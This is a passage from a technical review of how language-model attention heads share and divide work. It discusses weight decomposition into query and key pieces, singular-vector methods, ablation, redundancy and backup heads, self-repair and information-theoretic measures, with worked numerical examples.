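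For example, after "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces that give it 0.895 when everything else is removed. When an optimiser chose which of the other pieces to put back, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces are enough to produce the answer but do not suppress the computations that favour other words. Selecting pieces under this stricter test left 150 of them, and the lowest probability the optimiser found was then 0.443.

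The full decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, of which an average token needs 205. Keeping only the necessary pieces raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12 per cent of its training compute. The pieces also fail the strict test if the optimiser runs for long enough. After it has searched for harmful removals for 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.83, and after 320 steps it is 40.2. Identical predictions would have a KL divergence of 0.

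Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition would withstand much more adversarial removal of pieces than theirs does, but they do not want complete robustness. Many unused pieces each add a little noise that normally cancels, and an adversary could stop it from cancelling by removing only the pieces whose noise has a negative sign.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of pieces

The query weights of all the heads in a layer form one tall matrix, and so do the key weights. Query piece $i$ reads the destination token along a direction $r_i$ and writes a long vector with one slice $q_i^h$ for each head. Key piece $j$ reads the source token along $p_j$ and has slices $k_j^h$. Multiplying queries by keys then splits each head's score, before the softmax, into a sum over pairs of pieces:

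$$\text{score}^h(t,s)=\sum_i\sum_j (r_i\cdot x_t)\,(p_j\cdot x_s)\,\big(q_i^{h\top}R_\delta\,k_j^h\big)$$

The first two factors describe the tokens and are the same in every head, while the third is specific to each head. If one pair explains the attention of several heads, those heads respond to the same properties of the text and can differ only in the strength and distance of their response.

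The strength depends on distance through $R_\delta$, because the model uses rotary position encoding. This rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so their product depends on the offset $\delta=t-s$. For example, if slices have two coordinates and the rotation is 30 degrees per token, a query slice and a key slice, each of length 1, that line up at offset 1 give a strength of $\cos(30°\times(\delta-1))$. In another head, the slices of the same two pieces might line up at offset 7.

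| Offset | Strength in head 1 | Strength in head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | 1 |

So the same pair raises attention to nearby tokens in head 1 and to more distant ones in head 2. With only two coordinates, this pattern would repeat every twelve tokens. The real heads in this model have 128 dimensions, which rotate in pairs at different speeds. The pairs' contributions can add up to a pattern that does not repeat over the distances that matter.

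Bushnaq and colleagues can use the weights alone to calculate the strength of a pair at every offset, except for its sign, which they take from typical activations. This is an advantage over the QK attribution of Kamath and colleagues, which does not fully account for distance.

They standardise these strengths within each head before comparing heads. This shows at which offsets a pair is relatively strong, but it hides differences in scale between heads. Scale matters because a head whose scores are twice as large attends more sharply. Two heads can therefore look equally involved even though one's attention follows the pair much less closely.

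### Previous tokens and syntax boundaries

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to study layer 1, the second layer, and found 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use. Head 1.1 puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, so most researchers would call it a previous-token head. Several other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token, though less strongly.

One pair, query piece 316 and key piece 329, accounts for much of this attention in all of these heads. The query piece is necessary on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%, so the pair acts almost regardless of what the text contains. In several heads, the pair is strongest at short offsets and weak or negative at longer ones.

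When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated query piece 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating any other query piece had no distinguishable effect on average attention. This is good evidence that the heads depend on the same query piece. It does not show which key piece matters, because the ablation removes 316's interactions with all 48 key pieces at once. To test one pair, the researchers subtracted only the contribution of query piece 316 and key piece 329 from the attention scores on individual prompts, which also removed the attention to recent tokens.

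Query piece 316 has a second partner, key piece 119, which is necessary on 16 per cent of tokens. Key piece 119 is active on punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words such as "the" and "and". Together the two pieces direct attention to syntax boundaries, which could help the model close a bracket, continue a list in the same style or track whether it is inside a quotation. The range of this attention varies between heads.

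| Head | Attention to syntax boundaries |
|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.5 | A few tokens back |
| 1.1 | Mostly from a boundary token to itself |
| 1.2 | Weak, and only very recent |
| 1.3 | Less clear, apparently to fewer kinds of boundary and usually nearby |
| 1.4 | Many tokens back |

Bushnaq and colleagues note that some of these differences may come from other pairs, which compete for the same attention. Suppose the boundary pair adds 2 to the score of a comma ten tokens back in each of two heads, while the previous-token pair adds 4 to the score of the previous token in head A and nothing in head B. All else being equal, head A attends to the previous token about seven times as strongly as to the comma, while head B attends to the comma about seven times as strongly as to the previous token. Only head B would look like a long-range boundary head, although the boundary pair affects the scores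 equally in both.

The evidence for this second behaviour is also less direct. It consists of the pair's contributions to attention scores on many prompts. It doesn't include an ablation of key piece 119 or a test of whether later layers use the boundaries as suggested.

### "It is" and "there is"

Both of those behaviours rely on a query piece that is nearly always active. Query piece 308 is more selective and responds to verbs that link a subject to a description, such as "is", "seems" and "remain". But it is usually necessary only after "it", "there" or "here", as in "it is unusual" or "there is a problem", and not after "he" or "they".

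This is because a query piece affects attention only when there is a matching key piece earlier in the text, and this one has two strong partners. Key piece 218 responds to "it". Key piece 485 responds mainly to "there", but also to "here" and "it". The two detectors overlap but are not identical. In "make it probable", for example, the pair with 218 detects "it" but the pair with 485 does not.

The detectors are fairly crude. A verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The detectors also tend to occur with the same pieces of the value weights, which read the information the head will move. However, one value piece occurs with 485 and not with 218.

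Both detectors act mainly in head 1.3, with a smaller contribution from 1.5 and almost none elsewhere, which shows that VPD does not spread every behaviour over the whole layer. Some of the value pieces do extend over several heads, so other heads might carry related content, but head 1.3 largely determines the conditions for attending.

### Comparing what the heads read and write

Heads that share a query and key pair might still move different content. To check, Bushnaq and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between two heads' OV circuits, between their read matrices $W_{OV}^\top W_{OV}$, and between their write matrices $W_{OV}W_{OV}^\top$. The read matrix describes which directions a head reads and how strongly, and the write matrix does the same for the directions it writes.

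An invented example shows why all three are useful. Head 1 reads directions $a$ and $b$ and writes them as $c$ and $d$. The table compares head 1 with four possible partners, and different letters stand for perpendicular directions.

| Second head | Read similarity | Write similarity | OV similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ to $c$, $b$ to $d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ to $-c$, $b$ to $-d$ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
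| $a$ to $d$, $b$ to $c$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $e$ to $c$, $f$ to $d$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first partner is a copy of head 1, and the second cancels head 1 when both attend equally. The third uses the same directions as head 1 but connects them differently. The fourth writes different information to the same place.

Unrelated heads also overlap by chance, because each head uses up to 128 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. For random matrices of this size, the expected read or write similarity is about

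$$\frac{128}{768+128+1}\approx0.143$$

Simulations gave the same value. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the researchers weighted the directions by that variation and simulated a new baseline.

For the five heads with at least some previous-token attention, read similarities were close to the random baseline or slightly below it, while write similarities were close to it or slightly above. Head 1.1 had about as much read overlap with heads 1.0 and 1.2 as expected by chance, and much less with the rest. Results for the boundary behaviour were similar, with write similarities somewhat above chance.

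Bushnaq and colleagues say only that this "weakly suggests" that the heads carry different content. Splitting content across heads could increase capacity, since a single head can read at most 128 dimensions of the previous token, while five heads that read different dimensions could cover 640.

The comparison is reasonable evidence that the heads are not complete copies of each other. It is weak evidence about any single feature, because it averages over all the directions a head uses. If two heads gave equal weight to each of their 128 directions, chance alone would produce a similarity of about 0.167. If they also shared one direction exactly, the similarity would rise to only 0.172. Two heads could therefore write one feature together, as the three "Which" heads do, and still look unrelated by this measure.

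### Why one piece can span several heads

Most query and key pieces in the layer have weights of noticeable size in every head. Bushnaq and colleagues rightly treat this as weak evidence of shared computation, because even a large query slice has no effect on attention if it is perpendicular to the key slices it is multiplied with. For example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have length 5, but their dot product is 0. The sizes of the slices also depend on an arbitrary scale, as do those of an SAE's decoder slices.

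There is a further reason for caution, which applies even when a pair really does affect several heads. Suppose two heads each have a query circuit of their own that reads the same direction $r$. VPD could describe them with one piece per head, or with one piece for both, because

$$\begin{pmatrix}q^1\\0\end{pmatrix}r^\top+\begin{pmatrix}0\\q^2\end{pmatrix}r^\top=\begin{pmatrix}q^1\\q^2\end{pmatrix}r^\top$$

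The right-hand side still has rank one. Training penalises the number of necessary pieces, so it favours the single piece whenever the model needs both circuits on the same tokens. This happens whether the heads form a unit, duplicate each other, or respond to the same thing but serve different purposes.

One of the researchers acknowledged a version of this limit in the comments on a LessWrong post, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, saying that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in a layer if the model used all of them on every token or always used them together. The previous-token pair fits this description almost exactly. It is also unsurprising that several heads read the same direction for it, since a head that attends by distance alone needs a query and a key that hardly change with the text, and the average residual vector is an obvious source for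 both.

The finding that one pair drives attention in several heads establishes only that the heads read a common signal. It is still firmer than the corresponding result for a multi-token transcoder, because VPD's pieces have to add up to the model's actual weights, while a transcoder can make a tidy feature by subtracting one head's attention pattern from another's.

It is less clear whether these are the only sensible pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000 by one count, so VPD does not keep splitting pieces just because more are available. But separate runs did not find the same pieces. The average similarity between a piece and its closest match in another run was 0.28, where 1 would mean an exact match, compared with 0.01 for pieces at the start of training. The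 researchers are unsure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. It would be worth checking whether other runs also find a previous-token pair that spans the same heads.

### Singular vectors of single heads

Other researchers decompose the weights of one head at a time. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, use the singular value decomposition, which writes a head's QK circuit as

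$$W_{QK}^h=\sum_k\sigma_k\,a_k\,b_k^\top$$

Here the $a_k$ are perpendicular to each other, and so are the $b_k$. Each $a_k$ reads the destination token and interacts only with the $b_k$ that has the same index, whereas any query piece in VPD can interact with any key piece. The calculation is quick and needs no training.

These directions might not mean anything, so Franco and colleagues first tested them in a toy model with 20 features in ten dimensions. They trained the model to attend when one feature was present at the destination and another at the source. The strongest pair of singular vectors aligned with those two features. In a larger version, the singular vectors of a head with 20 such pairs of features learned to align with all of them. During training, the features of interest also became perpendicular to the others, which reduced interference and made the alignment possible.

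In real models nobody knows the features in advance, so the researchers tested whether a few singular vectors explain why a head attends to one token more than to the others, as they should if singular vectors match features. They used prompts in which the model must predict which of two people a sentence will name next. For the heads they examined in Pythia-160M, one to four of a head's 64 pairs of singular vectors were typically enough. When they rotated the singular vectors at random, a few pairs were no longer enough, so the result does not follow from the strengths $\sigma_k$ alone.

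The count can understate how many pairs affect a head's attention, because it stops as soon as the chosen pairs add up to at least the total. If one pair contributes 5 and three others contribute −1 each, the total is 2, so the count stops at one pair even though all four have an effect.

More importantly for shared features, the method cannot represent a pair as shared by several heads. It would list the previous-token pair separately for each head, and a researcher would have to notice the resemblance. Franco and colleagues mention earlier evidence that some singular vectors are nearly identical in several heads, but leave open whether heads use them in a coordinated way.

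The method can also merge what VPD separates. The "it" and "there" detectors share a query piece, so at a fixed offset their sum in head 1.3 is

$$r\,(\alpha\,p_{218}+\beta\,p_{485})^\top$$

where $r$ is the query direction and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the pairs' strengths. This has rank one, so on its own it would appear as a single pair of singular vectors. VPD can separate the two because the model needs them on different tokens, which is information that the weights of the head alone do not contain.

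### Testing the candidates for attention superposition

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example from a real language model of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in each head but clear when the heads are studied together. An April 2026 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues seems at first to supply one. They describe their decomposition as perhaps the first satisfying one for attention that involves several heads. Goodfire, the company where the project's core contributors work, says VPD can identify algorithms "even when they are distributed across attention heads".

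The two claims conflict less than they appear to. Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately avoid the term "attention head superposition" for their results. They reserve it for cases with more computations than heads, and say that this need not be true of every distributed computation. Luger and colleagues discuss only SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa in detail, and do not assess the three VPD behaviours. Their criterion is fairly easy to apply to those behaviours and to two earlier candidates.

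| Candidate | What one head shows | What the group adds |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token attention | Clear in head 1.1 | A common query and key pair |
| Syntax boundaries | Clear in some heads, obscured in others | The same condition at different ranges |
| "It is" and "there is" | Clear in head 1.3 | Little |
| Boundary heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 | Clear in each head | A more precise estimate of the space left |
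| "Which" feature in GELU-2L | Clear in each of three heads | A stronger total |

Previous-token attention fails because a researcher can recognise it from head 1.1 alone. It might still pass if the heads divide the content of the previous token between them, since each could then carry an odd selection of information that makes sense only when combined with the others. The heads differ weakly in what they read, which is compatible with such a division, but nobody has shown that any head's share is hard to interpret.

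The boundary heads also fail, because an incomplete signal can still be easy to understand. The three heads that build the "Which" feature fail too, because no test has shown that their sum represents anything different from what each head moves.

The syntax-boundary behaviour comes closest. Head 1.1 mostly attends to the previous token, so its response to punctuation is easy to overlook. Head 1.3 is hard to characterise even with the decomposition. Viewing the layer through one pair of pieces shows that these heads and the others respond to a common signal. But head 1.4's attention to distant boundaries is visible without any decomposition, so the behaviour is not hard to find in every head. At best, the group explains some minor attention that looks confusing in particular heads.

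That resembles another kind of example that Luger and colleagues would like to see. In MLP layers, researchers have found features hidden in the weak activations of many neurons. The standard example is a feature for Hebrew text. The equivalent for attention would be a behaviour that appears only in the weak activations of many heads, while each head's strong activations suggest some other sensible function. Syntax boundaries fit this description in head 1.1 but not in head 1.4.

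Even a behaviour that met the criterion would not be enough to show superposition in the narrow sense. One would also have to show that the layer has more behaviours than heads. For example, the two heads in the first section that identify "Which" only together would meet the criterion, although they share just one behaviour.

The size of the decomposition does not settle this. Layer 1 has 720 possible pairs of query and key pieces (15 × 48) and only six heads, but many pairs may do nothing, several may belong to one behaviour, and a single 128-dimensional head can hold many behaviours.

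VPD offers a practical way to look for a stronger case. A researcher could rank the pairs by how evenly each pair's effect is spread across the heads and how little of each head's attention it explains. Someone inspecting the heads separately would be most likely to miss the top-ranked pairs.

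## Removing heads to tell redundancy from distinct roles

Heads that respond to the same pair of weight pieces, or contribute equally to the same feature, can still affect the model's output in quite different ways, depending on what later layers do with the sum of the heads' outputs. Removing a head (ablation) can reveal these differences because it changes the sum that the later layers use.

### Equal contributions, unequal costs

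Suppose two heads each contribute 1 to a feature, so attribution assigns each half the credit. A later component, the reader, turns the sum into an output. The table shows how much of that output disappears when a researcher removes one head or both.

| Reader's output | Cost of removing one head | Cost of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(sum, 1) | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| sum | 1 | 2 | 0 |
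| max(sum − 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The interaction is the effect of removing both heads minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Suppose each head contributes 1 to the feature. If the later component that reads the feature caps the sum at 1, either head is enough and the two are redundant. If that component uses the whole sum, the heads are additive. If it responds only when the sum is above 1, the model needs both heads.

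In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call these arrangements OR, ADDER and AND gates, and describe a way to distinguish them without removing heads in pairs. Noising removes one component from an intact model, and denoising restores one component to a model stripped of the relevant information. Restoring one head gains 1 under the cap, 1 under the plain sum and 0 under the threshold, so denoising misses heads that work only together. Noising misses redundant heads, but combining the two results identifies all three cases.

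### Larger groups and Shapley values

Testing pairs of heads can miss redundancy among three or more. Suppose three heads each contribute 1 to a reader that caps the sum at 1. Removing any two of them leaves the reader's output unchanged, so every pair has an interaction of 0, but removing all three lowers the output by 1. Testing every possible group is infeasible, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small form about $2\times10^{43}$ groups.

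*Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, to attention heads. A head's Shapley value is the average improvement from switching it on, taken over every order in which the heads could be switched on, starting with all of them off. With two heads and a capped reader, the first head switched on adds 1 and the second adds 0. With a threshold, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each head's value is 0.5 in both cases, so Shapley values divide the credit fairly but do not distinguish redundant heads from heads that only work together.

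The same averaging also applies to the interaction. In the three-head example, a pair's interaction is +1 when the third head is off and 0 when it is on. The average, called the Shapley interaction index, is +0.5, which correctly indicates redundancy.

In practice, researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample of removal orders. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) also stops sampling a head's effect once fewer than half of the heads remain. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead removes 75 per cent of the heads at once. These choices affect which heads seem important. The table gives the expected effect of one head from a pair when the model has many other heads and the researcher switches them off at random.

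| Share of other heads off | Redundant pair | Additive pair | Pair that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Anything from none to half | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Anything from none to all (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 75 per cent | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the image-to-text study, removing heads one at a time made no significant difference on most samples. Removing more than half at once identified smaller sets of heads that accounted for the model's answers equally well. Redundancy among many of the heads would explain this, though a set chosen this way could leave out heads that work only in combination.

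### Pruning and backup heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from an English-to-French translation model. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The encoder, which reads the English text, has 96 heads. When each was removed on its own, only 8 changed the score significantly, and half of those removals improved it.

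If the 96 effects that Michel and colleagues measured by removing single heads simply added up, removing every head in the encoder would raise the score by about 2.6 points. But when they removed 80 per cent of the encoder's heads, starting with the least important, the score fell to about 30. Removing heads together does far more harm than the single effects suggest, so many of these heads must be redundant with others. Across the whole model, they could remove about 20 per cent of the heads without noticeable harm. In BERT, which they tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another, they could remove about 40 per cent. Performance dropped sharply in both models when they removed more.

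These experiments do not show which heads can replace which. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, which helps to raise the right name's logit above the other name's by 3.56 on average. When they knocked out all three heads, this difference fell by only 5 per cent.

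Eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues named backup name movers, had taken over. Before the knockout, four of them already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one mostly copied "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Attribution in the intact model would therefore have greatly underestimated how much some of these heads can contribute.

Despite their name, backup heads probably do more than fill in for missing heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024) note in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that these heads also copy names in ordinary text when no head has been removed. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) searched for the ability to copy names using only the weights and found 31 heads in GPT-2 Medium that earlier work had not classified as movers. So the ability is common, and the context seems to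 determine which heads use it.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied redundancy during training. Their small model has eight heads in its second layer and labels a character by finding the matching example in its input, much like the model in *Strategy Coopetition*. Accuracy was about 98 per cent whether they removed only the strongest head or all the others.

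Singh and colleagues describe the heads as additive, but accuracy cannot show this. Suppose that without any of these heads the model would guess between the two labels in the input, giving 50 per cent accuracy. Removing the strongest head lowers accuracy by about 2 points, removing the other seven lowers it by about 2, and removing all eight lowers it by about 50. The interaction is therefore about +46 points, the amount by which the joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops. Measured by accuracy, the strongest head and the other seven are redundant. Their contributions to the logits could still be additive, because accuracy stops rising once the correct label has the highest logit.

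Other versions of the model were trained with only one second-layer head ever active. Each learned the task almost perfectly but somewhat more slowly than the full model. Extra heads may therefore exist because they speed up learning, even if the trained model hardly needs them.

### When later layers compensate

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They removed whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. In one example, removing layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. When they removed middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in the answer's logit.

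Some of that recovery came from later MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the favoured answer. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, which causes a later MLP layer to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no other head has taken over. A small drop therefore doesn't show that another head does the same job.

Rushing and Nanda measured compensation for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the correct token's logit, without passing through later layers. They define self-repair as

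$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in models of various sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

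Part of it comes from normalisation, which divides the residual vector by a number $S$ proportional to its length before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, and dividing by the smaller number $S'$ enlarges everything that remains. If no other component changes,

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

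For example, suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head leaves 9.5, which rescaling raises to 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The drop is about two fifths smaller than the direct effect, even though no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this only a rough guide. They suggest freezing the normalisation during ablation. To find out whether another head takes over, researchers should also freeze the later MLP layers in one run and the later attention heads in another, because the total drop in performance reflects all these responses together.

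### Redundancy in larger models

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) looks for redundancy across a whole model at once. The method multiplies every head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and trains the gates to improve the model's predictions on a task. The researchers fit the gates twice, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0. A head is facilitating if its gate stays open both times, interfering if its gate stays closed both times, and irrelevant if its gate follows the pressure.

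If two heads are redundant, the pressure towards 0 can close either head's gate but not both, and which one closes may be random. The same head can therefore seem facilitating in one run and irrelevant in another. Nam and colleagues ran the method ten times on each of four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the models.

| Task | Heads that facilitate in every run | Heads that facilitate in at least one run |
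|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7 to 1.5 per cent | 68 to 73 per cent |
| Common sense | 3.0 to 18.7 per cent | 57 to 75 per cent |
| Mathematics | 18.3 to 38.3 per cent | 74 to 81 per cent |

This adds much to the older pruning results, which could have meant that a few heads were essential and many were useless. Here most heads belong to at least one sufficient set, but few belong to all. Some of the variation among sets could still come from imperfect training of the gates.

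The method does not show which heads replace each other. Ten runs are too few to identify them by looking for pairs in which exactly one of the two gates is open in each run. A model with 1,000 heads has about 500,000 pairs, and if each gate were open half the time at random, nearly 500 pairs would fit this pattern.

Nam and colleagues also used gates to look for distinct roles. They gave a model the same word tasks either as a list of examples or as an instruction, trained the gates to preserve one format and disrupt the other, and then tested them on a task left out of training. For forming plurals, gates meant to preserve examples reduced accuracy from 98 to 92 per cent on examples and from 98 to 0 per cent on instructions. Gates meant to preserve instructions reduced accuracy to 0 per cent on examples but also to 21 per cent on instructions. The two abilities clearly depend on partly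 different heads, but for this task only the gates meant to preserve examples separated them well.

Chen and colleagues tested their gates on the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 Small. They classified connections between components by whether noising, denoising or both had found them. They then removed one or two connections into the same component, and the results fitted the classification. OR gates almost always joined components to which Wang and colleagues had assigned the same function, while AND gates usually joined components with different functions. This supports the idea that heads with the same function can replace each other. But the proportions of the three gates depended heavily on the search method, so they don't reliably measure how common redundancy is.

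Chen and colleagues measured the effects by KL divergence, which is awkward for measuring interactions. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in logits. If two additive heads each shift the same logit by the same amount, removing both doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence. If removing either head alone gives a divergence of 1, removing both gives 4. This is 2 more than the sum of the separate effects, so the interaction is +2 and the heads look redundant. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) also compares joint and summed KL divergences for pairs of heads, so the same caution applies.

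Counting changed answers can mislead in a similar way. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied how models answer questions about an image that conflicts with what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the learned answer. Removing all 21 changed many answers, but for 85.5 per cent of these, removing any single head was not enough to change the answer. The study calls this redundancy, but single removals still reduced the learned answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. If the lead is 3 logits and five heads each independently add 1 to it, removing one head leaves a lead of 2 and the same answer, while removing four reverses the answer. These heads would look redundant if we only counted changed answers, even though their effects on the lead are additive.

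Interactions can also be negative. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) identified communities of heads and measured how much they help a model predict repeated text. It separately removed the five strongest induction heads, the rest of their community, and the whole community. In four models, the effects of removing the two parts added up to well over the effect of removing the whole. This would be expected if induction heads depend on other heads to find the match, since breaking either part would stop the process. The study also shows why control groups matter. In Pythia-2.8B, the community had 443 of the 1,024 heads, and removing a comparison group from the same layers eliminated 90.5 per cent of the benefit from repetition. That group shared 222 heads with the community because those layers didn't have enough other heads.

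### Measuring redundancy without removing heads

Information theory has its own definitions of redundancy. Partial information decomposition, as *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) explains, splits what two variables $X$ and $Y$ reveal about a target $A$ into four parts:

$$I(A;X,Y)=\text{Uni}_X+\text{Uni}_Y+\text{Red}+\text{Syn}$$

Each unique part is available from only one variable, the redundant part is available from either, and the synergistic part requires both. If $X$ and $Y$ are copies of one random bit and $A$ is that bit, all the information is redundant. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent random bits and $A$ records whether they differ, all the information is synergistic, because neither bit alone gives any information about $A$.

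*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) applies a time-series version of information decomposition to pairs of attention heads in models such as Gemma 3 4B. It measures how information in each pair persists over time, ranks heads by their average synergy and by their average redundancy, and subtracts the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), removing heads near the synergistic end of this ranking disproportionately harmed performance on complex tasks. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also ranks heads by synergy minus redundancy to choose which to ablate.

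The ablation result suggests the ranking has some practical value, but it is weak evidence about whether two heads duplicate each other. The method represents each head by the length of its output vector at each token, so two heads that write perpendicular directions with equal strength would look identical. Averaging over all partners also hides which heads are redundant with each other.

The synergistic-core study's definition of redundancy causes a further problem. It takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two variables provide separately. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are independent random bits and $A$ consists of both. $X$ and $Y$ each provide one bit about $A$ and have no information in common, but this definition gives one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy. Heads with completely separate roles could therefore score highly on both measures.

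*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses Harsanyi dividends, which assign to each group of heads whatever its subgroups do not explain. The study reports redundancy in every group of three heads it examined in three models, including GPT-2 and BERT. It calculates the dividends from attention statistics rather than ablations, so the result shows that these heads tend to attend in related ways, but not that the model could do without one of them.

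### How replacement values and averages change the result

The choice of replacement value can also change the measured interaction. Suppose two heads are always active together, each at strength 1, on half of all texts, so each contributes 0.5 on average. The table shows their interaction on a text where both are active. The last row shows resampling, which takes the replacement values from another text chosen at random.

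| Replacement | Redundant pair | Additive pair | Pair that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output on another text, averaged over texts | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Replacing heads with their averages fails here because the two averages are each 0.5 and add up to 1. Under the cap, replacing both heads leaves the output unchanged, so they seem irrelevant. Under the threshold, replacing one head lowers the output by 0.5 and replacing both lowers it by 1, so they seem additive. Resampling keeps the right signs, provided both replacements come from the same text.

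Even so, zero may not be the best choice, because later components may rely on a head's average output. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserve the fact that a head is moving some name but remove which one. Zero ablation also disturbs normalisation more than averaging or resampling does. Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its strongest direct effect. Zero ablation enlarged the remaining contributions on all of these tokens, average ablation on 98.75 per cent and resampling on 90.66 per cent. An interaction that keeps its sign under several replacement methods is more convincing than one measured with a single method.

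Averaging over texts can also hide effects that occur on only some of them. If removing a head reduces performance by 2 logits on 1 per cent of tokens and has no effect elsewhere, the average reduction is 0.02, which is easy to dismiss. If two heads are redundant on half the texts (an interaction of +1) and both needed on the other half (−1), their average interaction is 0, the same as for two heads whose effects add. Rushing and Nanda partly avoid this problem by examining the 2 per cent of tokens where a head's direct effect is greatest, but this still misses a backup head that has little effect until another head is removed.

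Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head removals on different kinds of text. The effects correlated across datasets with a coefficient above 0.5, so heads that were important on one dataset tended to be important on another. But with a correlation of this size, some heads could still matter mainly on one kind of text.

### Removing only part of a head's attention

A researcher can remove only what a head moves over certain distances or in certain contexts, instead of removing the whole head. In the earlier example with two occurrences of "Which", head 1 contributed 1.0 from the nearer one and 0.2 from the farther, while head 2 contributed 0.45 from each. If the reader caps the sum at 1, removing all of head 1 lowers the capped sum by only 0.1 and removing all of head 2 doesn't change it, so the heads look nearly redundant.

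Now suppose the researcher first removes what both heads move from the nearer "Which". The remaining sum is 0.65. Removing head 1 lowers it by 0.2, and removing head 2 lowers it by 0.45. Head 2 therefore matters more at long range, which removing whole heads would not have revealed. The researcher should make the cut after the softmax, because cutting earlier would increase the remaining attention weights.

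Researchers have run versions of this test limited to particular contexts. Wang and colleagues removed heads only at particular token positions, and Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda blocked attention between chosen parts of a factual prompt. None of the experiments described here limits ablation to a range of offsets for heads that share a feature, so this version is only a proposal.

### Exchanging attention patterns and OV circuits

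Another kind of test would separate where two heads attend from what they write. The obvious way is to exchange their attention patterns while keeping their OV circuits, and then to exchange their OV circuits while keeping their patterns. For heads in the same layer, however, these are the same test. Either exchange combines head 1's pattern with head 2's OV circuit and the reverse, and the layer adds up the results. For each source token, the output changes by

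$$-\big(A^1(t,s)-A^2(t,s)\big)\big(W_{OV}^1-W_{OV}^2\big)\,x_s$$

The exchange has no effect if the heads have identical attention patterns or identical OV circuits. A harmless exchange therefore cannot distinguish exact copies from heads that attend to different tokens but write the same content.

Copying in one direction avoids the problem. The researcher changes head 1 and leaves head 2 as it was.

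| Change to head 1 | Head 1's pattern | Head 1's OV circuit | What the change tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Its own | Its own | |
| Copy head 2's pattern | Head 2's | Its own | Whether it matters where head 1 attends |
| Copy head 2's OV circuit | Its own | Head 2's | Whether it matters what head 1 writes |

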